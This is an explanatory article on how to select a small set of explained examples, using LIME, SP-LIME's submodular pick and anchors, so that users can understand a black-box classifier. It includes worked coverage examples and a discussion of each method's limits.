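# Choosing representative examples to help users understand a machine-learning model

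## Why a user can study only a few examples

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as an email, a loan application or a photograph, to one of several classes. Most classifiers learn to do this from data. A developer supplies inputs with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match those answers. The result is usually a black box. Anyone can give it an input and read the output, but there are too many internal numbers, interacting in too complicated a way, for a person to work out why it produced that output.

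One way to learn about a black-box model is to look at its outputs on particular inputs. Here, an *example* is one input together with the model's output on it, with or without an explanation of that output. A model may process millions of inputs, but a person will study perhaps ten or twenty, so a person or an algorithm has to choose which ones. Researchers have proposed several quite different ways of choosing. It is less clear whether carefully chosen examples help people understand a model better than random ones do.

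### Trust in a prediction and trust in a model

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of trust in a model. A user can trust a single prediction enough to act on it, as when a doctor treats a patient for flu on a program's advice. A user can also trust the model as a whole, expecting it to behave reasonably once deployed. A hospital deciding whether to install the program needs the second kind of trust, which one good diagnosis does little to justify.

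People usually decide whether to trust a model as a whole by its accuracy on held-out data. The developer sets aside part of the data, trains the model on the rest, and counts how often it is right on the part set aside. But both parts come from the same collection, so any accidental pattern from the way the data was gathered appears in both, and a model that exploits the pattern scores well.

Ribeiro and colleagues studied a classifier that sorts posts from old internet newsgroups into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It scored 94% on held-out posts, but an explanation of one of its predictions showed that it relied on header words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either belief. "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those texts belong to the Atheism class, so the word is an excellent clue within this collection but useless elsewhere. Removing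 the headers does not fix the problem, because the classifier then relies on the names of frequent posters.

To measure the effect of this, the same researchers tested the classifier on 819 web pages per class from outside the newsgroups. It got 57.3% of them right, where random guessing would get 50%. They also trained a second version after deleting many of the suspect words by hand. It did worse than the first on held-out newsgroup posts (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%). A developer who chose by held-out accuracy would have deployed the first version, even though it was less accurate on pages from outside the newsgroups.

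Reading many posts is apparently not enough to notice the fault. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people looked through many of a classifier's mistakes on the same newsgroup data and still missed it. They add that many researchers had unwittingly published classifiers with this defect. The raw input and the output were visible, but nothing showed how they were connected, which is the reason to attach an explanation to each example.

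### How a LIME explanation works

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the method in the 2016 paper, is model-agnostic, which means that it uses only the classifier's outputs, not its internal workings. It explains the output on one input $x$ in five steps.

1. Break the input into parts that a person can recognise. For a text these are its words. For an image they are patches of neighbouring, similar pixels. A row of ones and zeros then records which parts are present, whatever the classifier itself works with internally.
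2. Switch parts off. LIME makes thousands of variants of the input, each with a random selection of the parts kept and the rest deleted (or greyed out, in an image).
3. Query the model. The classifier gives its output $f(z)$, typically the probability of the class in question, for every variant $z$.
4. Weight each variant by how close it is to the original. The weight is $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off. A text that has lost one word counts for a lot, and a text that has lost most of its words counts for little.
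5. Fit a linear model $g$ that uses at most $K$ of the parts. LIME first selects the $K$ parts with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes most weights to exactly zero, and then finds their weights by minimising the weighted squared error

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2,$$

where $z'$ is the row of ones and zeros for the variant $z$.

The user sees only the result, a short list of parts with a positive or negative weight for each. In the flu case, the list might show "sneeze" and "headache" counting towards the diagnosis and "no fatigue" counting against it. The doctor can compare this with what she knows about flu. In the newsgroup case, a reader who knows nothing about machine learning can see that "Host" is a bad reason to call somebody an atheist.

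$K$ keeps each explanation small enough for a reader to understand. A linear model with a thousand weights would follow the classifier more closely but would be too complex for a reader to understand. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) cites psychological research that says people can handle about four or five interacting variables at most. Ribeiro and colleagues allowed six words per explanation in one experiment with people and ten in another.

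### Why one explanation is not enough

An explanation this short holds only near the input it explains. LIME gives a *local explanation*, meaning that the weights describe how the output changes when this one text changes slightly. A word that matters a great deal in this text may not matter at all in another. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) also distinguish local from global understanding in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. Someone whose bank has turned down a loan wants the reasons for that decision, while someone checking the bank's model for bias wants to know what patterns it follows in general.

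A LIME explanation also does not show how far from the original example it still holds. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives an example from a model that rates the sentiment of sentences. In a sentence with "not bad", LIME gives the word "not" a positive influence, which is correct for that sentence. A user who assumes the same for a sentence with "not good" will wrongly predict the model's output.

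So a user who wants to judge the whole model has to look at several explained examples from different regions of the input space. The main limit is the user's time to read them, rather than the computing time to produce them. In 2016, a laptop could already explain one prediction of a model made of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds, though one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes. Explaining every item in a dataset soon produces hundreds or thousands of explanations, as *ExplainReduce* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) notes, and nobody reads that many.

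### The budget

Ribeiro and colleagues define a *budget* $B$, the number of examples a user is willing or able to inspect to understand a model. In their experiments with people, $B$ was six or ten. They justify a small budget by users' limited time and patience, which seems reasonable. Later work gives some idea of how quickly both run out.

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) paid people online to predict which university students would drop out. Participants saw an AI's suggestion, and most also saw an explanation of it. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, which 87% of the participants who saw that explanation did not follow. That figure probably overstates how many people ignored the explanation. The researchers concede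 that they hid the instruction too well, and they had put it in an easy case where the AI agreed with the answer everybody had already chosen. People who decided quickly were also no less accurate than those who took their time. Still, a designer would be wrong to assume that users read every explanation closely.

Memory is another limit. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) gave undergraduates 16 examples to study, then took the examples away before asking questions about the model. Some of the students reported trouble remembering what they had learned. All of them had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and they were paid by the hour to take part in person.

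More material can even do harm. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) describes an experiment in which people predicted the moves of a game-playing program. One group received every kind of explanation in the study, and another received none. At three of the decision points, the group with every explanation predicted worst and the group with none predicted best. The group with every explanation also took longer at every decision point than the sum of the times attributable to each explanation separately. Users seem to recognize the danger. In a survey question about the drawbacks of extra explanations, *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis* (2020) found that 15 of the 21 people who answered named the mental load, and seven feared losing sight of the most important factors.

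The size of each explanation also affects how many a user can study. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a survey, cites an experiment with 100 people in which larger explanations made users slower to respond and less satisfied. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, found that newly defined concepts affected people's performance more than repeated mentions of the same variable did, so six explanations full of unfamiliar terms may well take more effort to understand than ten plain ones.

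In the pilot studies for *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020), participants who were shown too many example images tended to look at only a random subset of them. With too few, they risked not having enough to go on. The researchers settled on 12 images per question as a compromise, and kept the whole session under 40 minutes to avoid fatigue. The paper reports the pilot finding in a sentence, without counts, so it is more a practitioner's observation than a measurement. But it means that showing users every example does not avoid the need to choose, because users then choose at random which ones to look at.

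None of these studies systematically varied the number of examples to find where people stop learning, so six, ten or 12 is a working convention. The right number surely also depends on the user. Doshi-Velez and Kim contrast decisions at a patient's bedside, which somebody must understand quickly, with scientific work or checks for discrimination, where a reader may be willing to spend hours. A few examples may be enough in principle. Seppäläinen and colleagues report that on many problems as few as five local explanations, if an algorithm chooses them well, can replace the full model with little loss. They measured how closely the explanations reproduce the model's outputs and did not test whether people understood them.

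### The pick step and the prediction test

Ribeiro and colleagues use the term *pick step* for selecting $B$ examples from a large set of inputs for the user to inspect. This step does not require explanations, and older tools helped users browse raw inputs and outputs and choose examples themselves. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that when explanations are available, the selection should take them into account to avoid showing users many examples that illustrate the same thing. Their procedure, submodular pick, repeatedly adds the example that increases coverage the most. The usual baseline is *random pick*, which selects the $B$ examples at random.

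To compare ways of picking examples, researchers need to measure how well users understand the model. Asking users is unreliable. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people's ratings of explanations predicted whether they could forecast the model's output correctly. The common alternative is a *prediction test*, also known as a test of simulatability, in which people forecast the model's output on new inputs, including its errors. *ConSim* (2025) divides the test into phases. The participant reads a description of the task, studies examples with the model's outputs and perhaps explanations, and then forecasts the outputs on new inputs. The score is the share of correct forecasts. The pick step determines which examples the participant studies.

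Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed an early form, *forward simulation*, in which a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. Taken literally, this task is too easy, because a LIME explanation of an input comes with the model's predicted probability, which reveals the output. Hase and Bansal therefore kept the explained examples separate from the test inputs. They compared performance on the same examples with and without explanations, and balanced the test so that the model was wrong as often as it was right, which kept people from scoring well by giving the true answer. They also ran a *counterfactual* version, in which participants see the model's output on one input and predict its output after someone edits that input.

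Test designers also have to decide whether participants may decline to answer. Hase and Bansal required participants to forecast on every input. In the anchors study, people could say "I don't know", which allowed separate measurements of *perceived coverage*, the share of new inputs on which a person feels able to forecast, and *human precision*, the share of those forecasts that are right. A user can have high perceived coverage but low precision, which means they feel they understand the model but often forecast wrongly.

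Researchers now apply the same test to language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had people predict a model's yes-or-no answers to altered versions of a question, and the model's own explanations improved their predictions. When other language models served as judges, the explanations helped the weaker judge about twice as much as the stronger one. Model judges are inexpensive, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that they can make predictions without using the explanations, in which case a good score no longer reflects what the explanations convey.

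### Five answers to "which examples?"

With a budget of ten, the answers on offer differ in what they take a good example to be.

- Ribeiro and colleagues, in the LIME paper, choose examples whose explanations between them show the features that the model uses most.
- In the anchors paper they choose explanations that apply to as many inputs as possible, each in the form of an *anchor*, an if-then rule that almost always fixes the model's output when it holds.
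- Work on prototypes and criticisms chooses typical cases of the data, together with the exceptions that the typical cases represent badly.
- Work on teaching starts from the user and chooses examples that correct what she wrongly expects, for instance about when to rely on a classifier, the subject of *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021).
- Alqaraawi and colleagues chose examples similar to the case in question, though they showed every participant the same ones and described the choice of examples as an under-explored topic.

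## Choosing examples that show the features the model uses most

Suppose a developer can review only six examples and picks six newsgroup posts at random. If all six explanations rest on the word "Posting", the last five teach her little new about the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues want the chosen set to be representative, meaning that its explanations together show how the model behaves across the data. They also want it to avoid redundancy, so that each explanation shows something the others do not. Submodular pick combines both requirements into a single score and searches for the set of examples that maximizes it. When used with LIME explanations, the method is called SP-LIME.

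An alternative to choosing examples is to fit one simple model, such as a small decision tree, to the black box's outputs on all inputs. *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction* (2020) points out that when the black box is complicated, the simple model may lose details needed to check the black box. A set of local explanations keeps more of those details. Ribeiro and colleagues intend such a set to be used alongside held-out accuracy.

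### From explanations to a score

SP-LIME takes a set of $n$ inputs and a budget $B$, and works in four steps.

1. Explain all $n$ inputs with LIME before the choice begins.
2. Put the weights in a table. The *explanation matrix* $W$ has a row for each input and a column for each feature, which for text means a word. The entry $W_{ij}$ is the absolute value of the weight that feature $j$ has in the explanation of input $i$, or zero if that explanation does not use the feature.
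3. Rate the features. The importance of feature $j$ is the square root of the sum of its column, $I_j = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_{ij}}$.
4. Choose greedily. Starting from an empty set, the algorithm adds the example that raises *feature coverage* the most, and repeats this until the set has $B$ examples.

The feature coverage of a set $V$ is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one chosen explanation:

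$$c(V) = \sum_{j} I_j \cdot \mathbb{1}\bigl[W_{ij} > 0 \text{ for some } i \in V\bigr].$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[\ldots]$ equals 1 if any chosen explanation uses feature $j$ and 0 otherwise. The importances favour features that matter across the data. Each feature counts only once, so an explanation that uses only features already covered by the set adds nothing.

Any increasing function of the column sum would give higher importance to features that explain many inputs, and Ribeiro and colleagues do not argue for the square root in particular. The square root narrows the gap between common and rare features, so a word with 100 times the total weight of another gets only ten times its importance.

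*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a survey by Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), gives the formula without the square root, which can change which explanation is chosen. For example, if all weights are 1, one explanation might have a single word that appears in nine explanations, and another might have two words that each appear in four. Without the square root, the first scores 9 and the second 8, so the first is chosen, but the square root changes the scores to 3 and 4, so the second is chosen.

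### A worked example

This example, modelled on one in the LIME paper, has five documents, five features and a budget of two. All weights are 1 or 0. Four documents use feature 2, so its importance is $\sqrt{4} = 2$. Two documents use feature 3, so its importance is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Features 1, 4 and 5 each occur in one document and have importance 1. The five importances add up to 6.41.

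| Document | Features it uses | Coverage on its own | Gain once document 2 is in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2, 3 | 3.41 | – |
| 3 | 2 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 4 | 2, 3 | 3.41 | 0 |
| 5 | 4, 5 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Documents 2 and 4 tie for first place, and the algorithm picks document 2. Document 4 would now add nothing, because the user has already seen both of its features. Document 5 scored poorly on its own, but both of its features are new, so the algorithm picks it next. Together, documents 2 and 5 cover 5.41 of the 6.41, missing only feature 1. No other pair covers more, although documents 4 and 5 cover just as much. Two documents picked at random would cover 4.19 on average.

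### Why the greedy choice comes close to the best

Mathematicians call a score *submodular* if it has diminishing returns. *Less is More* (2025), a paper on explaining image models, gives the standard definition. A function $F$ is submodular if, whenever a set $S$ lies inside a larger set $T$ and an item $a$ is in neither,

$$F(S \cup \{a\}) - F(S) \;\ge\; F(T \cup \{a\}) - F(T).$$

This condition means that an item adds at least as much to the smaller set as to the larger one. Feature coverage meets it because any feature new to the larger set is also new to the smaller one. Feature coverage is also *monotone*, meaning that adding an example never lowers it.

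Finding the set with the highest coverage is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows. This follows from the difficulty of an older problem called set cover, which asks whether some $B$ lists from a large collection together contain every item. Anyone who could always find the highest feature coverage could also solve set cover, by checking whether that coverage equals the total importance of all features. Trying every set is impractical even for 400 inputs, since there are about $2.6 \times 10^{19}$ ways to choose 10 of them. The greedy method picks 10 inputs after scoring 3,955 candidates.

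It cannot promise the best set, but it can promise a fixed share of the best coverage. Let $c^*$ be the highest coverage that any $B$ examples can reach, and $c_k$ the coverage after $k$ greedy steps. Adding all $B$ examples of the best set to the current set would gain at least $c^* - c_k$. Because returns diminish, the separate gains of those $B$ examples add up to at least their joint gain. So at least one of them would, on its own, add $(c^* - c_k)/B$ or more. The greedy step takes the best example available, and therefore closes at least $1/B$ of the remaining gap. After $B$ steps,

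$$c^* - c_B \;\le\; \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{B}\right)^{B} c^* \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{e}\, c^*,$$

which means that greedy selection always reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best coverage. For small budgets the bound is slightly better: 75% for two examples, 67% for six and 65% for ten.

The greedy method sometimes misses the best set. Suppose it must pick two of three documents: P with features {1, 2, 3}, Q with {4, 5, 6} and R with {2, 3, 4, 5}. Features 2 to 5 occur in two documents each and have importance 1.41, while features 1 and 6 have importance 1. R covers 5.66, against 3.83 for P or Q, so the algorithm picks R first. Either remaining document then adds only one new feature, which brings coverage to 6.66. P and Q together would have covered all six features, for a total of 7.66.

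*Guided-LIME* (Sangroya, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) lists the lack of an optimal solution as one of SP-LIME's limitations. It is probably the least serious one. In the example with P, Q and R, greedy selection still gets 87% of the best coverage, and the user misses one rare feature. But the guarantee covers only the score, and a user can learn little from a set that scores well. Madsen and colleagues make the related point that researchers who have validated the local explanations still have to validate the algorithm that selects among them.

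### What counts as covered

Feature coverage counts a feature's full importance as soon as one chosen explanation gives it any weight. Suppose "Host" has a weight of 0.4 in the explanations of fifty posts and 0.01 in the explanation of one other post. Its importance comes almost entirely from the fifty, but if the algorithm picks the other post, it counts "Host" as covered even though the user sees a weight too small to notice. One fix would be to multiply each feature's importance by its largest weight in any chosen explanation, instead of by 1 or 0. This score also has diminishing returns, so the greedy guarantee would still hold.

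The all-or-nothing rule causes the most trouble when there are few features. The iris dataset, for example, describes 150 flowers by four measurements. If each measurement is one column of $W$ and every explanation uses all four, the first example chosen covers all the features. Every later example adds no coverage, so the rest of the choice is arbitrary. Dividing each measurement into ranges and giving each range its own column reduces the problem.

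The matrix also drops the signs of the weights. In the "not bad" sentence from the anchors paper, "not" counts towards a positive rating. Once that sentence is in the set, the "not" in a "not good" sentence adds nothing to the score, even if it counts towards a negative rating there. But a reader may learn more from the second sentence after seeing the first, because the contrast shows that the effect of "not" depends on the word after it. A score with diminishing returns cannot reflect this, because the amount an example adds to it never grows as other examples are chosen. *Less is More* does not assume diminishing returns when selecting the image regions that explain an output, because pieces of evidence can reinforce each other. For SP-LIME, a simple remedy is to give each word one column for its positive weights and another for its negative weights, then run the algorithm as before.

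How much the lost signs matter depends on the model. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) applies SP-LIME to the iris data and uses six explanations to infer which measurements count for or against each of the three species. It notes that this inference holds globally because the task is simple. Six explanations would not support the same inference for a model in which the direction of a feature's effect depends on context, and users most need several examples for models of that kind.

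The importance rating is also questionable, because the column sum favours features that occur in many explanations. A word with a weight of 0.1 in 100 explanations has importance $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$. A word with a weight of 0.9 in four explanations has only $\sqrt{3.6} \approx 1.90$, though it dominates the output wherever it occurs. *NormLime* (2019) proposes a weighted average of a feature's absolute weights over only those explanations that use it. Such a rating would put the rarer word first. This would help a developer looking for rare but decisive clues, such as the name of one frequent poster, but chance errors can more easily distort an average over only four explanations. Sangroya and colleagues cite earlier work that found LIME's importance score to be an unreliable guide to the whole model and found that how explanations are combined affects the usefulness of the result.

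Feature coverage also doesn't measure how many inputs an explanation applies to. An explanation can contain several important words but describe the model correctly for only one unusual post. Seppäläinen and colleagues instead choose local explanations by how well they reproduce the model's outputs across the data.

### Noise in the explanations

SP-LIME does not check the explanations it uses, so their errors affect which examples it chooses. LIME generates random variants of an input, so two runs on the same input can produce different explanations. *"Why Should You Trust My Explanation?"* (2019) ran LIME repeatedly on artificial data with known right answers and found that different runs could select different features. In SP-LIME, this changes which entries of $W$ are non-zero, and those entries alone determine which features an example covers.

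Ribeiro and colleagues expected LIME to be fairly robust to this noise because it gives more weight to variants close to the original. *GLIME* (2023) instead concludes that the weighting contributes to the instability. The weights are typically very small, so most variants hardly influence the fit, and LIME needs many of them to produce a stable explanation. One version of GLIME samples variants near the original and weights them all equally. *Regional Explanations* (2026) still lists instability between runs among LIME's limitations. It adds that the width $\sigma$, which sets how near a variant must be to count, is hard to choose when there are many features, and that the usual sampling ignores dependencies between features.

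The square root gives small errors disproportionate influence. A word that enters a single explanation by accident, with a weight of 0.01, has importance $\sqrt{0.01} = 0.1$. Together, ten such words have the same importance as one word with a total weight of 1. The first few picks will probably cover the common words regardless of noise. Later picks depend on the rare words that remain, so an accidental word can easily decide which example is chosen. This follows from the formula. A developer can find out how often it happens in practice by running SP-LIME twice with different random seeds and comparing the two sets.

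Errors in explanations can also make them too similar. In the same 2019 experiments, a known decision tree divided the data into six regions. Three features mattered everywhere, and others mattered only in particular regions. LIME found the three shared features but missed the regional ones. When the researchers drew the variants from a range ten times narrower, LIME found the three features that mattered in one of the regions. With the wider range, explanations from different regions look alike, so submodular pick would treat those regions as redundant and could leave most of them out.

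In *GraphLIME*, Huang, Yamada and colleagues (2020) give an idea of how much noise can enter the matrix. They added ten random features to each publication in two citation networks, trained classifiers that were right on more than 80% of test cases, and then explained 200 test cases. LIME's explanations mostly contained between one and four of the random features, while those from their own method, GraphLIME, rarely contained any. GraphLIME explains the output on a publication using nearby publications in the network rather than random variants. The comparison puts LIME at a disadvantage because it ignores the links between publications. A classifier may also make some real use of a random feature, in which case LIME would be right to include it.

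Huang and colleagues applied submodular pick, unchanged, to explanations from their method, GraphLIME. GraphLIME's weights are never negative, so the matrix loses no signs, but the user cannot see whether a feature counts for or against a prediction. With budgets of 5 to 30 examples, a simulated user (a program that applies the explanations by a fixed rule) identified the better of two classifiers more often with GraphLIME than with LIME, which did only slightly better than guessing. Submodular pick chose the examples for all the methods, so the result is evidence about the explanations, not about submodular pick.

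LIME has many modified versions. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey, describes S-LIME, which estimates how many variants a stable explanation needs, and MeLIME, which offers several ways to generate more suitable variants. US-LIME concentrates on variants near the decision boundary, where the model's output switches from one class to another. Each version can produce a different matrix from the same model and inputs, and therefore a different set of examples. Anyone who presents such a set as representative should report which version of LIME they used and its settings.

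### Images have no shared columns

In a collection of texts, the column for "Host" has the same meaning in every row. Images have no such shared columns, because LIME's patches, called superpixels, differ from photograph to photograph. The seventeenth patch of one photograph doesn't correspond to the seventeenth patch of another. Importance and coverage are undefined without shared columns.

Ribeiro and colleagues suggested describing superpixels by something comparable across images, such as their colours, but left the idea to future work. Colour alone would be crude, since it would put snow and a white wall in the same column. Madsen and colleagues think there are so few methods for combining local explanations because of this kind of difficulty. Outside tabular data, it is hard to check that two explanations show different behaviour. Even with text, SP-LIME has to simplify by treating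 each document as a bag of words, which discards word order.

Some papers use the name SP-LIME for a different procedure. *Underwater SONAR Image Classification and Analysis using LIME-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Natarajan and Nambiar, 2024) presents SP-LIME as a version of LIME for images and calls Quickshift and SLIC its submodular optimisation algorithms. These algorithms divide a single image into superpixels and do not choose which images to show a user. The method in *Less is More* does select regions one at a time by how much each adds, but those regions also come from a single image. A paper that reports using SP-LIME on images has therefore not necessarily solved the problem that Ribeiro and colleagues left open.

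### The cost of explaining everything first

SP-LIME has to explain all $n$ inputs before it can choose ten of them. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues gave a figure of ten minutes per image for the Inception network. At that rate, explaining 400 images takes about 67 hours, and 10,000 images take more than two months. Computers are faster now, and several machines can share the work, but the number of queries to the model stays the same. With 5,000 variants per input, 400 inputs require two million queries, which matters if the model is slow or its owner charges for each query. The greedy choice takes very little time by comparison.

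Explaining only a random sample of the data, and letting submodular pick choose from that, takes less computation. Sangroya and colleagues describe this as one of SP-LIME's two usual modes; the other is to explain the full dataset. But the 2020 survey that used the iris data notes that SP-LIME needs a sample that represents the entire data space, and a random sample may not. If a fault affects 1% of inputs, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing it, and submodular pick then cannot show it to the user, however many examples it selects.

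Sangroya and colleagues choose the sample more deliberately. Their method, Guided-LIME, uses formal concept analysis, a technique from the early 1980s that groups objects by the attributes they share.

1. Turn each feature into a yes-or-no attribute.
2. Derive rules from the training data, of the kind "inputs with these attributes usually have that one too".
3. Keep the rules that cover the most data with the least overlap.
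4. Find inputs that follow these rules, select a varied subset, and pass it to SP-LIME.

They tested this with random forests, which are models made of many decision trees, on the iris data, records of heart patients and data about people's incomes. They increased the number of features in each dataset by 25% by adding random ones, then counted how often a random feature ranked first or second in an explanation. On all three datasets, averaged over 100 runs, this happened less often with Guided-LIME than with SP-LIME on a random sample. They did not include SP-LIME on the full data in this test, so the results do not show how much a user loses by explaining only part of the data.

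A second test gives only indirect evidence about that loss. It compared calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Guided-LIME came closer to the original model's average calibration error than random sampling did in all six comparisons, though in one case by only 0.004. In the runs without planted features, explaining the full dataset came closer still on all three datasets. This is weak evidence that the explanations are accurate, because two models can have the same calibration error and still disagree on many inputs.

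Guided-LIME also selects inputs using only the training data, not the model's outputs. It can find inputs that represent common patterns in the data, but it can't search for inputs on which the model behaves strangely. Madsen and colleagues noted in their 2021 survey that nobody had yet applied the approach to text.

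## Choosing explanations that apply to as many cases as possible

Feature coverage does not take into account how many inputs an explanation describes. This number would be hard to include for linear explanations, because nobody can tell which inputs they describe. Ribeiro and colleagues raised this objection to their own method, LIME, in their 2018 anchors paper, calling it *unclear coverage*. Their example was the word "not", whose positive weight in "not bad" misleads a reader about "not good". LIME uses a distance to decide which variants of an input count as near, but readers never see that distance and could not compute it in their heads. The point at which an explanation stops being accurate also varies from input to input. Applying a linear explanation takes effort too, because the reader has to add up the weights of the features in a new input.

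The anchors paper replaces the list of weights with an if-then rule. A rule contains the conditions under which it applies, so a reader can check whether it applies to any new input. The pick step can also use these conditions to choose the rules that together apply to the most inputs, regardless of which features they use.

### What makes a rule an anchor

Suppose a model rates the sentence "This movie is not bad" as positive. One candidate rule is "if the sentence contains 'not' and 'bad', predict positive". The algorithm tests this rule by generating variants of the sentence that keep those two words and change others at random. If the model rates at least 95% of the variants as positive, the rule is an anchor.

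More exactly, let $x$ be the input, $f(x)$ the model's output, and $A$ a set of conditions that all hold for $x$. Let $D$ be a distribution of variants of $x$, and $D(z \mid A)$ the same distribution restricted to variants that meet the conditions. The *precision* of the rule is

$$\mathrm{prec}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{D(z \mid A)}\bigl[\mathbb{1}[f(z) = f(x)]\bigr],$$

and $A$ is an anchor if its precision is at least $\tau$, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. The *coverage* of the rule is the probability that a variant from the unrestricted distribution $D$ meets its conditions. If a new sentence lacks "not" or "bad", the rule gives no prediction, and the reader knows that this explanation won't help her there.

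Both quantities depend on how the algorithm makes variants. For text, it replaces words with others of the same part of speech, preferring similar ones, so that the sentence stays coherent. For tables, it keeps the values that the rule mentions and samples the rest of the row from the validation data. For images, it keeps some patches and covers the rest with another picture.

Ribeiro and colleagues give example anchors for three models, each made of 400 decision trees. In a model that predicts income, one anchor is that people who have never married and have no capital gains or losses earn at most $50,000. In a model of loans, a credit score of 649 or less is enough for the prediction "bad loan". A third model, which predicts whether released prisoners will be re-arrested, predicts re-arrest for unmarried black men with one to five prior offences whose crime was not against property. Ribeiro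 and colleagues conclude that this model would be unfair if courts used it for bail decisions.

### Searching for the widest rule

An input with 12 features has 4,096 possible sets of conditions, and a long text has far more. The algorithm can't test them all, so it builds each rule one condition at a time.

1. Start with the empty rule, which applies to everything.
2. Extend each rule in the current set by one more condition that holds for $x$. Discard any extension whose coverage is no higher than that of the best anchor so far, because further conditions can only lower it.
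3. Estimate the precision of the remaining candidates by sampling variants and querying the model. Keep the ten most precise.
4. Check which of the ten are anchors. If the samples leave it unclear whether a rule reaches 0.95, draw more.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no candidates remain, then return the anchor with the highest coverage.

The algorithm keeps ten rules at once, which makes it a *beam search*. If it kept only one, a bad early choice would spoil the result, because the algorithm never removes a condition.

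The film sentence can illustrate this search with invented numbers. In the first round, "not" alone might have a precision of 0.60, "movie" 0.55 and "bad" 0.25. None qualifies as an anchor, but all stay in the beam. In the second round, "not" and "bad" together reach 0.98 and become the best anchor so far. The search will never sample "not", "bad" and "movie" together, because adding "movie" can't make the rule apply to more cases.

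Step 3 takes most of the computation, because every sample requires a query to the model. Drawing the same number of samples for every rule would waste queries on clearly bad rules and might not be enough to tell the good ones apart. The algorithm therefore uses KL-LUCB, a method for *multi-armed bandit* problems, in which a gambler wants to find the best of several slot machines with as few pulls as possible. Here each candidate rule is a machine, and a pull means drawing one variant that meets the rule's conditions and checking whether the model's output stays the same.

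To find the single best rule, KL-LUCB keeps a confidence interval around each rule's precision. At each step it samples the rule with the highest estimated precision and, among the others, the rule with the highest upper bound. It stops when the second rule's upper bound exceeds the first rule's lower bound by no more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The version for the beam does the same for a set of ten. Ribeiro and colleagues set $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and the allowed error probability to $\delta = 0.05$, so with 95% probability every rule in the beam is at most 0.1 less precise than the worst of the true top ten. The tolerance only affects which candidates survive a round, since a rule must still pass the separate test against 0.95 to become an anchor. They did not examine how sensitive the results are to these settings.

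The search always finds some anchor, because a rule that lists every feature of the input completely determines the output, but such a rule is useless for any other input. Each explanation in the 2018 paper took between a few seconds and a few minutes. At a minute each, explaining 1,000 validation cases would take about 17 hours.

An earlier version, described in *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), greedily built a single rule, looking for the shortest one that was precise enough. It used the rule's length to approximate the reader's effort and did not compare coverage directly. Short rules usually apply widely, but a rule with the one condition "works in fishing" would apply to far fewer people than a rule with the two conditions "never married" and "no capital gain".

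### Choosing rules by the cases they cover

The pick step takes the anchors for the validation cases and chooses $B$ of them. Its score is *case coverage*, the share of the $n$ cases to which at least one chosen rule applies:

$$C(V) = \frac{1}{n}\,\Bigl|\bigcup_{A \in V} \{\, i : A \text{ applies to case } i \,\}\Bigr|.$$

The search for a single anchor measures coverage over variants of one input, while case coverage is measured over real cases. The two are close for tables, because the variants come from validation rows, but for text the search uses only rewordings of one sentence. Like feature coverage, case coverage has diminishing returns, so the greedy method has the same guarantee.

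Suppose there are ten cases, four candidate rules and a budget of two.

| Rule | Cases it applies to | Number of cases | Gain once A is in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 | – |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 7, 8, 9 | 3 | 3 |

A and B are the two widest rules, but they overlap on four cases and together cover only six. The greedy method picks A first. B would then add only case 6, so the method picks D instead, for a total of eight. (A and B tie for first place, and starting with B would also lead to eight.) A random pair from this list covers 6.3 cases on average, so ranking explanations by how widely each applies on its own can do worse than choosing at random.

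None of the four rules applies to case 10. If case 10 is unusual, its anchor may apply to no other case, and the pick step will choose that anchor last. Case coverage favours common behaviour, so it suits a user who wants to know what the model usually does better than one who is looking for a rare fault. Feature coverage also favours what is common, but an unusual document can still be picked early if it introduces several new words.

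The score also counts a case as covered whenever a rule applies to it, even if the model's output differs from the rule's prediction. This affects few cases when the rules are precise. Models that give the same output in most cases are a bigger problem. If a fraud detector outputs "no fraud" on 97% of transactions, the empty rule "always predict no fraud" has a precision of 0.97, and so do most rules with one harmless condition, such as "the payment was in euros". Two or three rules like that could cover nearly every transaction without giving the user any information about fraud. The three models of 2018 did not have this problem because Ribeiro and colleagues trained them on balanced versions of the data. A user whose model gives one output in most cases could raise the threshold $\tau$ or run the pick step separately for each output.

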